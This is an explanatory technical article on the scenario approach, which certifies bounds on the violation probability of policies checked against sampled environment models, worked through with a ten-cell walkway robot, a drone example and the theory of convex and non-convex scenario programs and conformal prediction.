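# The Scenario Approach to Verifying Safety Across Sampled Environment Models

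## What is being checked when a policy is tested against many possible environments?

The scenario approach is a statistical method for judging a decision that must work under conditions that can't all be listed. The user tests the decision against every condition in a finite sample, then derives an upper limit on the probability that it fails under the next conditions it meets. Control engineers, chiefly Marco Campi, Giuseppe Calafiore and Simone Garatti, developed the method in the 2000s. Since 2020, researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically, have applied it to agents that act step by step, such as delivery drones. In that setting, each sampled condition is an environment model, a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond to the agent's actions.

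### A robot on ten cells

As an example, a robot stands on the first cell of a narrow walkway of ten cells. In each cell it can wait, which leaves it where it is, or step forward. When it steps forward, it slips over the edge with probability v. Otherwise it moves to the next cell, or off the end of the walkway if it is on the tenth.

This is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the ten cells, plus "across" and "fallen"), a set of actions, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the robot's chance of slipping in cell seven is the same however long it took to get there.

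A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. "Always step forward" is a policy, and so is "wait in the first cell forever", which never leads to a fall but never gets the robot across. Whether a policy is good depends on the specification, the precise safety requirement. The specification here requires the robot to reach the far side without falling, with probability at least 0.9, so some falls are allowed but the waiting policy fails.

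Model checking uses an algorithm to compute, to numerical precision, whether a given model meets a specification. For the walkway, we can do this by hand, working backwards. The robot gets across from the tenth cell with probability 1 − v, from the ninth with probability (1 − v)^2, and from the first with probability (1 − v)^10. The policy passes at v = 0.01, where the probability from the first cell is 0.904, and fails at v = 0.02, where it is 0.817. The boundary is at v = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.0105.

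Programs such as PRISM and Storm do this kind of calculation on models with millions of states. The alternative, statistical model checking, estimates the same probability from simulated runs, with a stated error probability. It requires less knowledge of the model's internal workings but can be slow when the true probability is near the threshold. At v = 0.01, the true value is so close to 0.9 that it takes about 18,000 simulated crossings to reduce the standard error to half the gap.

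The result of the check applies to the model, not to the actual system. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about provable guarantees across the field, and adds that engineers used to match model and system by hand, in an ad hoc way. If the designer uses v = 0.01 in the calculation and the floor is wetter than that, the arithmetic is still correct, but the robot falls more often than the specification permits.

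Proposals for AI with safety guarantees, such as the guaranteed safe AI framework, rely on a proof that a system behaves acceptably in a world model, a learned or hand-built model that predicts the results of an agent's actions. Nobody can show that any single world model is the right one, so a proof that covers a set or distribution of them gives some protection against choosing the wrong one, to the extent that the real world resembles the models covered.

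### When the slip probability is unknown

Suppose nobody can tell the designer what v is, because it depends on the damp, which changes from day to day. In a parametric MDP, the transition probabilities are expressions in one or more parameters, and putting in values for the parameters gives an ordinary MDP. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) defines an uncertain parametric MDP as a parametric MDP together with a probability distribution over its parameter values. The paper allows the distribution to be unknown, provided that independent samples can be drawn from it.

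Parameters have an advantage over the more common interval MDP, in which each transition probability lies within its own range. The usual methods for interval MDPs treat the ranges at different states as independent. For a drone flying through a valley, this means the wind can be at its worst for each position separately, pushing north beside one obstacle and south beside the next on the same day. Badings and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect it to give overly pessimistic results. Their second example is a network protocol, where the rate at which a channel loses packets does not depend on whether the protocol is probing the line or sending data. A shared parameter captures the dependence between states. On the walkway, the same v applies in all ten cells because the same damp floor lies under all of them.

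Now suppose v has a distribution. The floor is dry on 98% of days, with v = 0.002, and wet on the other 2%, with v = 0.05. A robot that always steps forward gets across with probability 0.980 on a dry day and 0.599 on a wet one, so whether the policy passes depends on what is being checked.

The policy passes in one model, where the floor is dry. This is ordinary model checking, and the result is only as reliable as the guess that the floor is dry.

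The policy does not pass in every model the distribution can produce, because it fails on the wet days. A designer who insists that it pass in every model must reject it or find a better one because of two days in a hundred. Sometimes that is the right requirement, but it can also make every design fail. Badings and colleagues observe that a drone may be able to fly in most weather even though no policy can get it through a rare storm.

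The scenario approach checks whether a policy passes in all but a small fraction of possible environment models, such as two per cent. In *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) explain that the designer gives up robustness against all situations and settles for robustness against the large majority, but can decide how large that majority must be.

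Requiring a design to satisfy every possible condition can greatly worsen its performance. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) gives a toy problem in which the minimum objective value is one million if the design must satisfy every condition, but zero if it may fail with a probability just above one in a million. Calafiore and Campi use the example to show how much a tiny tolerance for failure can improve performance. It is also a warning about safety, because the entire improvement comes from neglecting improbable conditions.

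### The violation probability

The fraction of failing models has a name, the violation probability, or risk. Write u for a set of parameter values, M[u] for the MDP that results from them, and P for the distribution over u. The violation probability of a policy π is

V(π) = P{u : π fails the specification in M[u]}.

On the walkway, V = 0.02. Calafiore and Campi introduced this measure for engineering designs in general, where a design x must satisfy a constraint that depends on an uncertain quantity δ, and V(x) is the probability of drawing a δ for which x breaks the constraint. Badings and colleagues use the complement, which they call the satisfaction probability. They count a model as satisfactory if some policy meets the specification in it, even if the policy differs between models, so their figure measures what is achievable in each environment, not how well any one policy fixed in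 advance would do.

The 0.9 in the specification is the required probability that the robot gets across on any one day, allowing for slips. The violation probability is the probability of a day on which the robot misses that requirement. Averaging over both slips and days can hide the days on which the robot fails the specification. If ten days in a hundred were wet instead of two, the robot would still get across 94 per cent of the time overall and pass a test against 0.9, even though it would fall in two out of five crossings on wet days. The violation probability would be 0.1 because it counts each wet day as a failure. The two figures do combine into an overall guarantee. If the specification holds in all but a fraction ε of models, the robot gets across with overall probability at least 0.9 × (1 − ε), which is 0.882 for ε = 0.02.

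Calafiore and Campi let P represent either how often conditions actually arise or only the relative importance the designer attaches to them. In both cases, the samples are drawn from P and the risk is measured under P, so the violation probability depends on both the policy and P.

Computing V directly requires knowing which parameter values fail and how much probability P gives them. On the walkway, the failing values are those above 0.0105, so V is the probability that v exceeds 0.0105. If v is uniform between 0 and 0.02, V is about 0.48. If v never rises above 0.01, V is zero. With P unknown, the model gives no reason to prefer either answer, and further analysis of the robot won't provide one.

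Knowing P would not be enough either, because the failing values are rarely as easy to find as on the walkway, where a higher v is always worse. Badings and colleagues give an example of a small chain of states with one parameter between 0 and 1, where the probability of reaching a certain state must be at most 0.13. The parameter values that pass form two separate stretches, from 0.13 to 0.525 and from 0.89 to 1, so checking the two ends of the range would reveal little about the middle. With hundreds of parameters, the passing region is too complicated to write down. One existing technique approximates this region directly, but according to Badings and colleagues it cannot handle more than tens of parameters or an unknown distribution.

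The literature is a little unclear about how hard the exact problem is. In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) state, citing earlier work by others, that it is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance, even when the distribution is known. In a revision of that paper, Badings and colleagues, who include most of the same people, write only that an exact solution is infeasible. For practical purposes, the two claims are equivalent.

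A scenario is one sampled environment model or, in the general theory, one sampled constraint. Model checking determines whether the policy passes or fails in each of N scenarios. Scenarios can come from observation as well as from a simulator. Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), in *The scenario approach*, treat them as observed instances of whatever is uncertain, and recommend the method when the uncertainty involves parts of the real world too complicated to model well. The owner of the walkway could measure the floor on N mornings, build the MDP for each morning, and check the policy in all of them without specifying a distribution for the damp.

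The violation probability V can be above zero even if no sampled environment produces a violation. If 2% of mornings are wet, the chance that fifty independently sampled mornings are all dry is better than one in three. A sample can support at most a certificate, which is a statement of the form "with confidence 1 − β, the violation probability is at most ε", where β is the allowed probability of drawing a sample for which the stated bound is false.

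### From control design to verification

The idea of satisfying constraints "with high probability" goes back to work by Charnes and Cooper in the 1950s. Control engineers could require a design to satisfy its constraints with a chosen probability or to satisfy them always, but both requirements lead to problems that are in general very hard to solve. In 2005, Calafiore and Campi proposed replacing the infinitely many constraints with N randomly drawn ones, solving the resulting finite problem, and bounding the probability that its solution violates a newly drawn constraint. *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) applied the idea to a wide class of control problems.

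In their 2009 survey, Campi and colleagues design a compensator with two adjustable numbers to cancel random noise in a system with four uncertain coefficients. They draw 5,206 versions of the system and choose the two numbers that minimize the worst output variance among those versions. The minimum is 1.16. They can then claim, with β = 10^−10, that the variance exceeds 1.16 in at most one per cent of all versions. Using the same sample to choose and certify a design is harder to justify than testing a design fixed beforehand, and much of the theory exists to deal with this difficulty.

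*The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti, 2008) found the exact distribution of the violation probability for one class of convex problems and proved that it bounds all other convex ones. (A convex problem is, roughly, one where any local optimum is also the global optimum.) For a design with ten variables, ε = 0.01 and β = 10^−5, this reduced the number of scenarios required from 8,675 under the earlier bound to 2,942. The method is still used in control. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) builds on it and describes its use in controllers where each scenario is a sampled course of disturbances over the planning period.

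Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the scenario approach to the verification of MDPs in a paper at TACAS 2020. They use a model checker to evaluate each sampled MDP, then apply the scenario bounds to the results. The number of samples they need does not depend on the number of states or parameters, although checking each sample takes longer in a large model. Badings and colleagues corrected a technical error in the bounds, which made the bound for samples with failures slightly more conservative, so their revision is the version to rely on.

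Their main example is a drone that has to carry a payload across a valley. The model has 900 weather parameters and around 10,000 states, and the specification requires a safe arrival with probability at least 0.9. From 5,000 sampled weather conditions, with all wind directions equally likely, they estimate that no policy meets the specification in a share of conditions between about 0.054 and 0.094, with β = 0.0001 for each bound. Sampling, checking and computing the bounds took nine and a half minutes. When they made a northward push twice as likely as a push in any other direction, the bounds rose to 0.168 and 0.230.

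## What does the basic bound say, and why does it hold for any distribution?

The bounds for the drone rest on an argument that takes only a few lines when the designer settles on the policy before drawing any samples. Take a policy π that would fail the specification in more than a fraction ε of environment models, so that V(π) > ε. In one model drawn from P, the policy passes with probability 1 − V(π), which is less than 1 − ε. In N models drawn independently, the probabilities multiply:

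Pr{π passes in all N models} = (1 − V(π))^N < (1 − ε)^N.

A policy this bad can pass every check only by luck, and (1 − ε)^N is an upper limit on the probability of that luck. To keep it at or below β, the designer needs (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. Taking logarithms, and turning the inequality round because ln(1 − ε) is negative, gives

N ≥ ln(β) / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.01, the right-hand side is 458.2. So if a policy passes in 459 independently drawn models, the designer can claim with 99% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of all models. If it fails in even one of the 459, this version of the argument gives no certificate.

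On the walkway, where V = 0.02, the policy of always stepping forward would pass all 459 sampled mornings about once in ten thousand attempts. The formula can also be solved for ε, which gives ε = 1 − β^(1/N). Fifty dry mornings in a row therefore give a weak but valid bound of ε = 0.088 at 99% confidence.

Since ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small, N is roughly ln(1/β)/ε. At ε = 0.01, dividing β by ten requires only about 229 more samples, so 2,292 passing samples are enough for β = 10^−10. Reducing ε requires many more samples, since dividing it by ten multiplies N by about ten.

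### Why the distribution drops out

The proof depends on P only through V(π). Once the policy and the specification are fixed, each sampled model fails the check with probability V(π), so checking N models is like tossing the same biased coin N times. This is true whether P is a smooth curve, a mixture of dry and wet mornings, or a distribution over 900 correlated weather parameters. The proof covers every value of V(π) above ε, so the designer doesn't need to know the actual value.

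The proof requires the draws to be independent, so that their probabilities multiply, and to come from the same P that defines V. The bound holds for any P, but it applies only to failures under the P that was sampled.

Without knowledge of P, the designer can't draw a stronger conclusion from a policy passing all N sampled models. A policy whose violation probability is slightly above ε passes all N with probability very close to (1 − ε)^N, so for some policy and some P, any stronger claim would be false more often than its stated confidence allows.

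The general theory in Garatti and Campi's *The risk of making decisions from data* (2021) also assumes no knowledge of P, which describes how uncertainty arises, and it allows both the decisions and the uncertain quantities to come from generic sets. The paper removes the technical condition of non-degeneracy, which seldom holds in non-convex problems. Badings and colleagues rely on that result to apply the method to all standard temporal specifications, such as reaching a goal within a given number of steps.

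### Why the size of the model does not matter

The formula does not depend on the number of states or parameters because the model checker reduces each sampled model to a single pass or fail. A model with ten million states counts as one coin toss, just as the walkway does. Only the checking time differs. In the benchmarks of Badings and colleagues, checking a thousand samples took between about 0.1 and 157 seconds.

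Because the certificate depends so little on the model, it contains little information about it. With 900 parameters, 459 samples leave nearly all combinations of weather untried. The certificate bounds the total probability of the combinations that cause failure but does not show which ones they are.

Locating the parameter values at which a system violates its requirements takes more samples as the number of parameters grows. In *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026) run a model checker at sampled parameter values and fit a polynomial to the results to predict the outcome at unchecked values. Their sample size is (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + m + 1), where m is the number of coefficients in the polynomial. A polynomial of degree two in the drone's 900 parameters has 406,351 coefficients, which at ε = β = 0.01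 would require about 81 million samples, compared with 459 for the basic bound. Chi and colleagues also report that the exact fit can overfit at the sample sizes the formula prescribes. In their experiments they use a modified fit that lacks the guarantee, then measure its errors on fresh, independently drawn models, so they are again testing something fixed beforehand.

### Setting the requirement after seeing the sample

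So far, the requirement of 0.9 was fixed before sampling. Suppose instead that the model checker first computes the robot's probability of crossing safely in each of N sampled models, and the designer then takes the lowest of these values as the requirement. The same formula still holds, even though every sampled model now passes by construction.

To see why, imagine ranking all possible models from worst to best by the robot's probability of crossing, and marking the worst ones until their total probability is ε. The marked group depends on P, not on the sample. If at least one sampled model is marked, then every model that does worse than the worst sampled one is also marked, so those models have total probability at most ε. The claim "at most a fraction ε of models do worse than the worst one seen" can therefore be false only if all N draws miss the marked group, which happens with probability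 (1 − ε)^N. Ties between models can only make the probability of a false claim smaller.

This is Theorem 1 of Badings and colleagues, who prove it differently. They express the search for the requirement as an optimization problem with one variable, τ, and look for the smallest τ that is at least the computed probability in every sampled model. Their example sets an upper limit on the probability of a bad outcome, so the worst value is the highest. They then apply a theorem that Campi and Garatti proved for convex problems in 2008. For a problem with d variables, it limits the probability of a false certificate to the sum of C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) over i from 0 to d − 1. With d = 1, only the first term remains, which is (1 − ε)^N.

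With confidence 1 − β, the satisfaction probability is at least β^(1/N), where N is the number of samples. (Badings and colleagues use β for the confidence itself, so their formula has 1 − β in place of β.) With 10 samples, the bound is 0.794 at 90% confidence and 0.631 at 99%. With 100 samples, it is 0.977 and 0.955. In the small chain of states from their paper, the highest probability among ten sampled parameter values was 0.142, so with 90% confidence, at least 79.4% of parameter values keep the probability at or below 0.142.

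The designer gives up control of the requirement, which depends on the samples. If a hundred sampled mornings on the walkway include a wet one, which happens 87% of the time, the requirement drops to 0.599 and every possible morning meets it. If they are all dry, the requirement is 0.980, and the certificate at 90% confidence allows up to 2.3% of mornings to fall short of it; 2% actually do. The certificate is correct in both cases, but only the 0.980 requirement would satisfy someone who wanted 0.9.

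Badings and colleagues show the same drift in a model of a protocol that resends lost packets. They computed the threshold ten thousand times using 1,000 samples each time, and ten thousand times using 10,000. With the larger samples, the lower bound on the satisfaction probability at 99% confidence rose from 0.9954 to 0.9995. But the thresholds were also higher on average, and so easier to meet, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an extreme case.

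### When some of the samples fail

Usually the requirement comes first and some sampled models fail it. The ranking argument extends to this case. Let the designer ignore the k worst sampled values and set the requirement at the next worst. More than a fraction ε of models do worse than that only if at most k of the N draws landed in the marked group, and the probability of this is the binomial sum

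C(N, 0)(1 − ε)^N + C(N, 1) ε (1 − ε)^(N−1) + ... + C(N, k) ε^k (1 − ε)^(N−k).

This bound holds if the designer chooses k before sampling, but the number of failures is known only afterward. Badings and colleagues therefore prove the bound for every k from 0 to N − 1 at once, so that it covers the number observed. They allow each of the N statements a probability of at most β/N of being false, so the probability that any of them is false is at most β. Their Theorem 2 sets the binomial sum equal to β/N instead of β, with k as the observed number of failures, and solves for ε. The satisfaction probability is then at least 1 − ε. With 20 failures in 100 samples, it is at least 0.654 at 90% confidence and 0.622 at 99%.

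For a requirement fixed in advance, dividing by N is unnecessary. Each sampled model fails independently with probability V, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution with parameters N and V. If k failures are observed, the exact binomial bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the largest value of V at which k or fewer failures would still have probability at least β. Whatever the true V, the bound falls below it only when k is so low that the probability of k or fewer failures is less than β. Such results have total probability less than β, so the bound holds with confidence at least 1 − β. For 20 failures in 100 samples at 90% confidence, the bound on V is 0.261, so the satisfaction probability is at least 0.739.

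The lower bounds on the satisfaction probability at 90% confidence compare as follows:

| Samples | Failures | Theorem 2 | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.631 | 0.794 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.388 | 0.550 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.933 | 0.977 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.654 | 0.739 |

When the requirement is fixed, the bounds in both columns need the same assumptions, so there is no reason to use the weaker one. With no failures, the exact binomial bound is the same as the 459-pass formula.

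The gap narrows in large samples, since dividing β by N loosens the bound only as much as a stricter confidence level would. For the drone with equally likely wind directions, the published bounds of 0.054 and 0.094 on the share of impossible conditions imply that about 7% of the 5,000 sampled conditions failed. The exact binomial bounds would have been roughly 0.060 and 0.087 at the same confidence.

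Unlike the binomial bound, Theorem 2 holds for all values of k simultaneously. Suppose the designer sees from the hundred results that lowering the requirement from 0.9 to 0.85 would reduce the failures from 20 to 3. Because Theorem 2 already covers k = 3, the designer may adopt 0.85 and claim a satisfaction probability of at least 0.876 with 90% confidence. The binomial bound for 3 failures is 0.934, but it isn't valid here because the designer used the results to choose the requirement.

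### What ε and β mean for the robot

β concerns the draw of the sample, which happens once. ε concerns the draw of each new environment afterwards. A designer with an unlucky sample has a bad policy every day until somebody notices, whereas an unlucky environment lasts for one day.

β is a probability calculated before the sample is drawn, so "99% confidence" does not mean that a given certificate has a 99% chance of being true. Suppose a workshop tests a thousand policies, each on 459 freshly sampled models, and every policy has a violation probability just above 0.01. About ten will pass, and all ten certificates will be false. β limits how often a bad policy gets a certificate, but the proportion of certificates that are false also depends on how many bad policies were tested, which cannot be determined from any sample of environments.

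Lowering β weakens the bound only slightly, so the usual practice is to make β negligible. Badings and colleagues demonstrate this small effect on a model of unreliable electronic components with 25,000 samples, where raising the confidence from 90% to 99.99% lowered the certified share of failing models only from 0.736 to 0.733.

A full account of the robot's risk must also include λ, the rate of falls the specification allows within a single model. On the walkway, λ is 0.1.

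Now suppose the designer deploys the policy only if it passes in all N models, and ask for the probability that the robot is deployed and falls on its first day. One of three things must have happened:

- the policy was bad (V above ε) and passed anyway, which has probability at most β;
- the policy was good but the day brought a model in which it fails the specification, which has probability at most ε;
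- the policy meets the specification in that day's model and the robot fell all the same, which has probability at most λ.

The probability that at least one of them happens is at most λ + ε + β. With λ = 0.1, this bound is 0.12 after 459 passes and 0.110001 after 1,375 passes, which is enough for β = 10^−6. Nearly all the remaining risk then comes from the specification, and further sampling can remove at most another 0.01.

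For a policy fixed in advance, the sum is slightly larger than necessary. Such a policy is either bad or good, so the first item can't add to the other two, and the larger of β and λ + ε is enough. The full sum is safe to use when the sample influences the choice of policy, because the same procedure may then produce a good policy from one sample and a bad one from another.

Certificates for several requirements combine by the same addition. In *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, Calafiore (2026) proves that if each certificate has its own ε and β, the probability of violating at least one requirement is at most the sum of the ε's, with confidence at least 1 minus the sum of the β's. The certificates don't have to be independent, so they can all use the same sample of environments. For example, a robot might have to cross without falling and also arrive on time. If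 each requirement is certified at ε = β = 0.01 from the same 459 mornings, the robot meets both in at least 98% of models, with 98% confidence.

### The same law in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts guaranteed margins of error around the forecasts of any model, including a neural network. The user sets aside data that was not used to build the model, scores each item by how badly the forecast missed, sorts the scores, and picks one near the top as the margin. Setting the requirement after the sample is the same procedure, except that each score is the robot's probability of falling in a sampled model and the user picks the largest.

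The simplest conformal guarantee has an even shorter proof than the scenario bound. If N sampled models and one new model are all drawn the same way, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the worst, so the new model is worse than all the others with probability 1/(N + 1). If the user discards the r worst sampled models, the new model is worse than all the remaining ones with probability (r + 1)/(N + 1). This requires only exchangeability, a weaker condition than independence, which means that the order of the data carries no information.

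O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) formalized the connection in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*. They write the choice of margin as a scenario problem with one variable and r discarded samples, then derive the conformal guarantee from the scenario theorems. They also use a conformal argument to derive the known result that, for a class of convex scenario problems with d variables, the solution violates a new constraint with expected probability at most d/(N + 1).

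The two guarantees account differently for the randomness of the sample. The margin's violation probability is random because it depends on which data the user drew. Calafiore shows that, for independent draws from any continuous distribution, this probability follows a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and N − r. Its mean is (r + 1)/(N + 1), the conformal figure. With r = 0, the chance that the violation probability exceeds ε is (1 − ε)^N, the scenario bound. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (2026) describes this family of distributions as common to both fields.

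As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains, the usual conformal guarantee controls only the mean violation probability, while the tail shows how often a sample is unlucky. With 99 sampled environments and no discards, the mean is 1%, but one such set in ten gives a violation probability above 2.3%, and one in a hundred gives one above 4.5%. A designer who draws a single set and then runs the robot for years should care about this tail, whose probability β bounds.

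If only the next environment matters, the expected violation probability is enough, and ε and β need not be kept separate. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that this expectation equals the probability, over the sample and the new draw together, that the new draw is a violation. With 459 samples that is 1 in 460, or about 0.2%, whereas adding ε and β gives 2%.

Reading the number of failures off the sample causes the same problem in conformal prediction as in Theorem 2. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) compare methods for estimating the set of states a system can reach. They criticize earlier work for using the observed number of violations to set the conformal error rate, a rate the user has to fix in advance. The correction divides β among all the possible counts. They prove that the corrected conformal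 bound is strictly looser than the exact binomial bound from the same number of fresh samples. Of the methods they compare, only scenario optimization with discarded samples produces both the design and its guarantee from one set of data.

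## What changes when the policy is chosen with the same models that certify it?

The bounds so far require the designer to choose the policy before drawing any models. In practice, designers often draw a few hundred models, search for a policy that meets the specification in all of them, and then want a certificate for that policy. The (1 − ε)^N argument does not apply in this case, because the search favors policies that happen to suit the sample.

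Suppose a designer has a list of 1,000 candidate policies, each of which fails in 10% of models, and the candidates fail independently. Each policy passes 50 sampled models with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, but the probability that at least one of the thousand passes is 99.4%. A designer who keeps a policy that passes and treats it as fixed in advance will falsely claim, with 99% confidence, that it fails in at most 8.8% of models. If the list existed before the sample, the designer can easily correct the bound. The chance that some bad policy on the list passes is at most 1,000 times the chance for a single bad policy, so the designer sets 1,000 × (1 − ε)^50 equal to β = 0.01 and gets ε = 0.206.

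With a more flexible search, the chosen policy can pass in every sampled model and still have a violation probability of 1. Suppose the walkway has two lanes, only one of which is dry on any morning, and a sensor whose exact reading never repeats. A policy could store the reading and the dry lane for each sampled morning, take the stored lane if today's reading is in the table, and otherwise wait in the first cell forever. This policy passes in every sampled model and fails in virtually all others, however many mornings are sampled. *Learning by Compression* (Garatti and Campi, 2026) gives a geometric example of the same failure, in which points are drawn uniformly from a circle and the smallest convex shape containing them is chosen. That shape misses the rest of the circle, so its violation probability is 1.

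Both the table and the shape depend on every item in the sample. Campi and Garatti's theory bounds a decision's violation probability based on how much of the sample the decision depends on.

### The convex case

In a convex scenario program, the designer chooses d numbers, written together as x, to minimize a cost while satisfying one constraint for each of N scenarios. The cost and all the constraints are convex. Write x* for the solution. Campi and Garatti's theorem of 2008, which the previous section used with d = 1, is

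Pr{V(x*) > ε} ≤ Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), with i running from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N.

The theorem depends on support constraints. A scenario is a support constraint if removing it alone changes the solution. With two variables, the lowest point of a region enclosed by convex constraints is typically a corner where two of them meet, and deleting any other constraint would not move that point. In general, a convex problem with d variables has at most d support constraints, however many scenarios there are.

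The proof is simplest for problems that always have exactly d support constraints, which Campi and Garatti call fully supported. Draw d scenarios, solve the problem, and let F(v) be the probability that the solution's violation probability is at most v. Now draw N scenarios instead. Some group of d among them determines the solution, and all C(N, d) possible groups are equally likely. The first d scenarios form that group exactly when the solution they give also satisfies the other N − d. If the solution has violation probability v, this happens with probability (1 − v)^(N−d). Therefore

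Pr{V(x*) > ε} = C(N, d) ∫ (1 − v)^(N−d) dF(v), with v running from ε to 1.

F is still unknown, but when the integral is taken from 0 to 1, the right-hand side must equal 1 for every N ≥ d. Only F(v) = v^d satisfies all these conditions. Substituting it gives the binomial sum, which does not depend on the distribution P. A problem with fewer support constraints has a smaller risk, so the sum is an upper bound in that case.

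The compensator from the first section has two adjustable numbers, and the worst variance, which the designer minimizes, counts as a third variable, so d = 3. Its 5,206 scenarios match the simpler formula (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) for ε = 0.01 and β = 10^−10. Under the theorem, about 2,900 scenarios are enough for the same certificate, and all 5,206 lower ε to about 0.0056 at the same β.

### Judging the design by its observed complexity

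Many problems have far fewer support constraints than variables, and for these the bound based on d is too pessimistic. Campi and Garatti therefore proposed a "wait and judge" approach, in which the designer solves the problem first, counts the support constraints, and then states the bound. This count, called the complexity of the solution, can be computed by solving the problem again with each scenario left out in turn.

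Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, show how closely the violation probability follows the complexity. They draw 1,000 points in 400 dimensions and find the lowest limit in each dimension that no point exceeds. A point is a support constraint if it has the largest value in at least one dimension. Each point includes a random shift common to all 400 dimensions, so a few points with large shifts can set many of the limits. When they solve the problem 100,000 times for each of two distributions, the violation probabilities are distributed quite differently, but in both cases they stay close to the value predicted from the complexity.

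Their theorem turns this into an interval. For an observed complexity k, the designer solves for t in

C(N, k) t^(N−k) − (β/2N) Σ C(i, k) t^(i−k) − (β/6N) Σ C(i, k) t^(i−k) = 0,

where i runs from k to N − 1 in the first sum and from N + 1 to 4N in the second. When k is less than N, the equation has exactly two solutions that are zero or greater. One minus the smaller solution is the upper end of the interval for the violation probability, and one minus the larger is the lower end, or zero if that is negative. With confidence 1 − β, the violation probability lies between the two ends, whatever P is.

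In an example from Garatti and Campi, a manufacturer uses 2,000 scenarios of resource use to decide how much to produce at each of 50 workplaces without exceeding the supply of two resources. The solution has complexity 4. At β = 10^−6, this bounds the risk of running out at 0.014, whereas the bound based on the number of variables (d = 50) is 0.045.

The width of the interval depends on both k and N. With 2,000 scenarios and k = 46, the interval runs from 0.009 to 0.047 (k/N is 0.023). Little of this width comes from not knowing the distribution of the risk. That distribution is known for a fully supported problem with 46 variables, and the upper limit at the same β would still be about 0.042. The interval narrows as N grows.

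The proof extends the one for fully supported problems. The number of support constraints, k, now varies, so there is an unknown distribution F for each possible k. The probabilities must still add up to 1 for every sample size, and the proof finds the worst risk that these conditions allow by giving each sample size a weight. In the equation, sample sizes below N have weight β/2N and those above N have weight β/6N, and these weights sum to β over all those sample sizes.

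### Discarding scenarios

A designer may want to ignore a few extreme scenarios because they make the design expensive. In 2011, Campi and Garatti bounded the risk of a convex design that violates k scenarios, which the designer may pick after seeing the whole sample. For any particular k scenarios, the solution from the remaining N − k must violate all of them, and a solution with violation probability v does so with probability v^k. Adding this up over all C(N, k) choices gives

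Pr{V > ε} ≤ C(k + d − 1, k) Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), where i runs from 0 to k + d − 1.

With d = 1, the factor in front is 1, which gives the formula for ignoring the k worst sampled values. If the designer of the compensator discards 20 of the 5,206 versions, the certified risk rises from about 0.56% to 1.44%, and the worst variance among the remaining versions falls. Garatti and Campi describe these bounds as useful in practice but not tight. They also point out that finding the best scenarios to discard is hard because the problem is not convex.

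Their alternative is to let the solution violate any scenario, with a penalty of ρ times the size of the violation, and to count every violated scenario as part of the complexity. The problem remains convex, and the interval formula still applies under a mild condition. The manufacturer tries 22 values of ρ and picks one that raises production by 50%, but also raises the complexity from 4 to 46 and the upper limit on risk from 0.014 to 0.047. Since the manufacturer chooses among 22 certificates after seeing them, the confidence is 1 − 22β, which hardly differs from 1 − β at β = 10^−6.

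The fraction of sampled scenarios that a solution violates is a biased estimate of its risk, because optimization pushes the solution up against the constraints. The complexity corrects for this bias because it also includes the scenarios that stop the solution from moving further.

### Decisions that are not convex

Searching for a policy is generally not a convex problem. In a convex problem, the midpoint between two acceptable designs is always acceptable. Suppose a robot must choose the same lane at two junctions. Going left at both always succeeds, and so does going right at both, but the policy halfway between them, which tosses a coin at each junction, succeeds only half the time.

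Without convexity, the number of variables no longer limits the number of support constraints. The 2019 interval also assumes non-degeneracy, which means that solving again with only the support constraints gives the same solution. This seldom holds in non-convex problems. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi assume neither convexity nor non-degeneracy in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*. Their theory covers any fixed procedure that turns a sample into a decision satisfying every sampled constraint, even if the procedure stops at a mediocre solution or doesn't optimize at all. The designer looks for a support sub-sample, a part of the sample from which the same procedure would produce the same decision.

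The proof applies the argument for a fixed policy to each group of scenarios that could determine the decision. If the decision produced by k of the N scenarios has a violation probability above ε(k), it satisfies the other N − k scenarios with probability at most (1 − ε(k))^(N−k). There are C(N, k) groups of size k, so the probability of a false certificate is at most the sum of C(N, k)(1 − ε(k))^(N−k) over k from 0 to N − 1. Campi and colleagues choose ε(k) so that this sum equals β. With 1,000 scenarios and β = 10^−6, a decision that depends on 6 scenarios has a certified risk of 5.4%, and one that depends on 11 has a certified risk of 7.7%.

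A tighter bound is possible if the procedure also meets three consistency conditions, which Garatti and Campi set out in their 2019 paper:

- The order of the scenarios makes no difference to the decision.
- Adding scenarios that the decision already satisfies leaves it unchanged.
- Adding scenarios of which it violates at least one changes it.

Any procedure that finds the true optimum, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, meets them. An extra constraint that the optimum already satisfies can't move it, and one that it violates must. Garatti and Campi later proved an upper limit under these conditions without assuming non-degeneracy. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, restate it as an equation like the one above, without the second sum. It can be rearranged into a simpler form. Imagine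 N independent trials that each fail with probability ε. The certified risk is the value of ε at which

N ε × Pr{exactly k failures} = β × Pr{more than k failures}.
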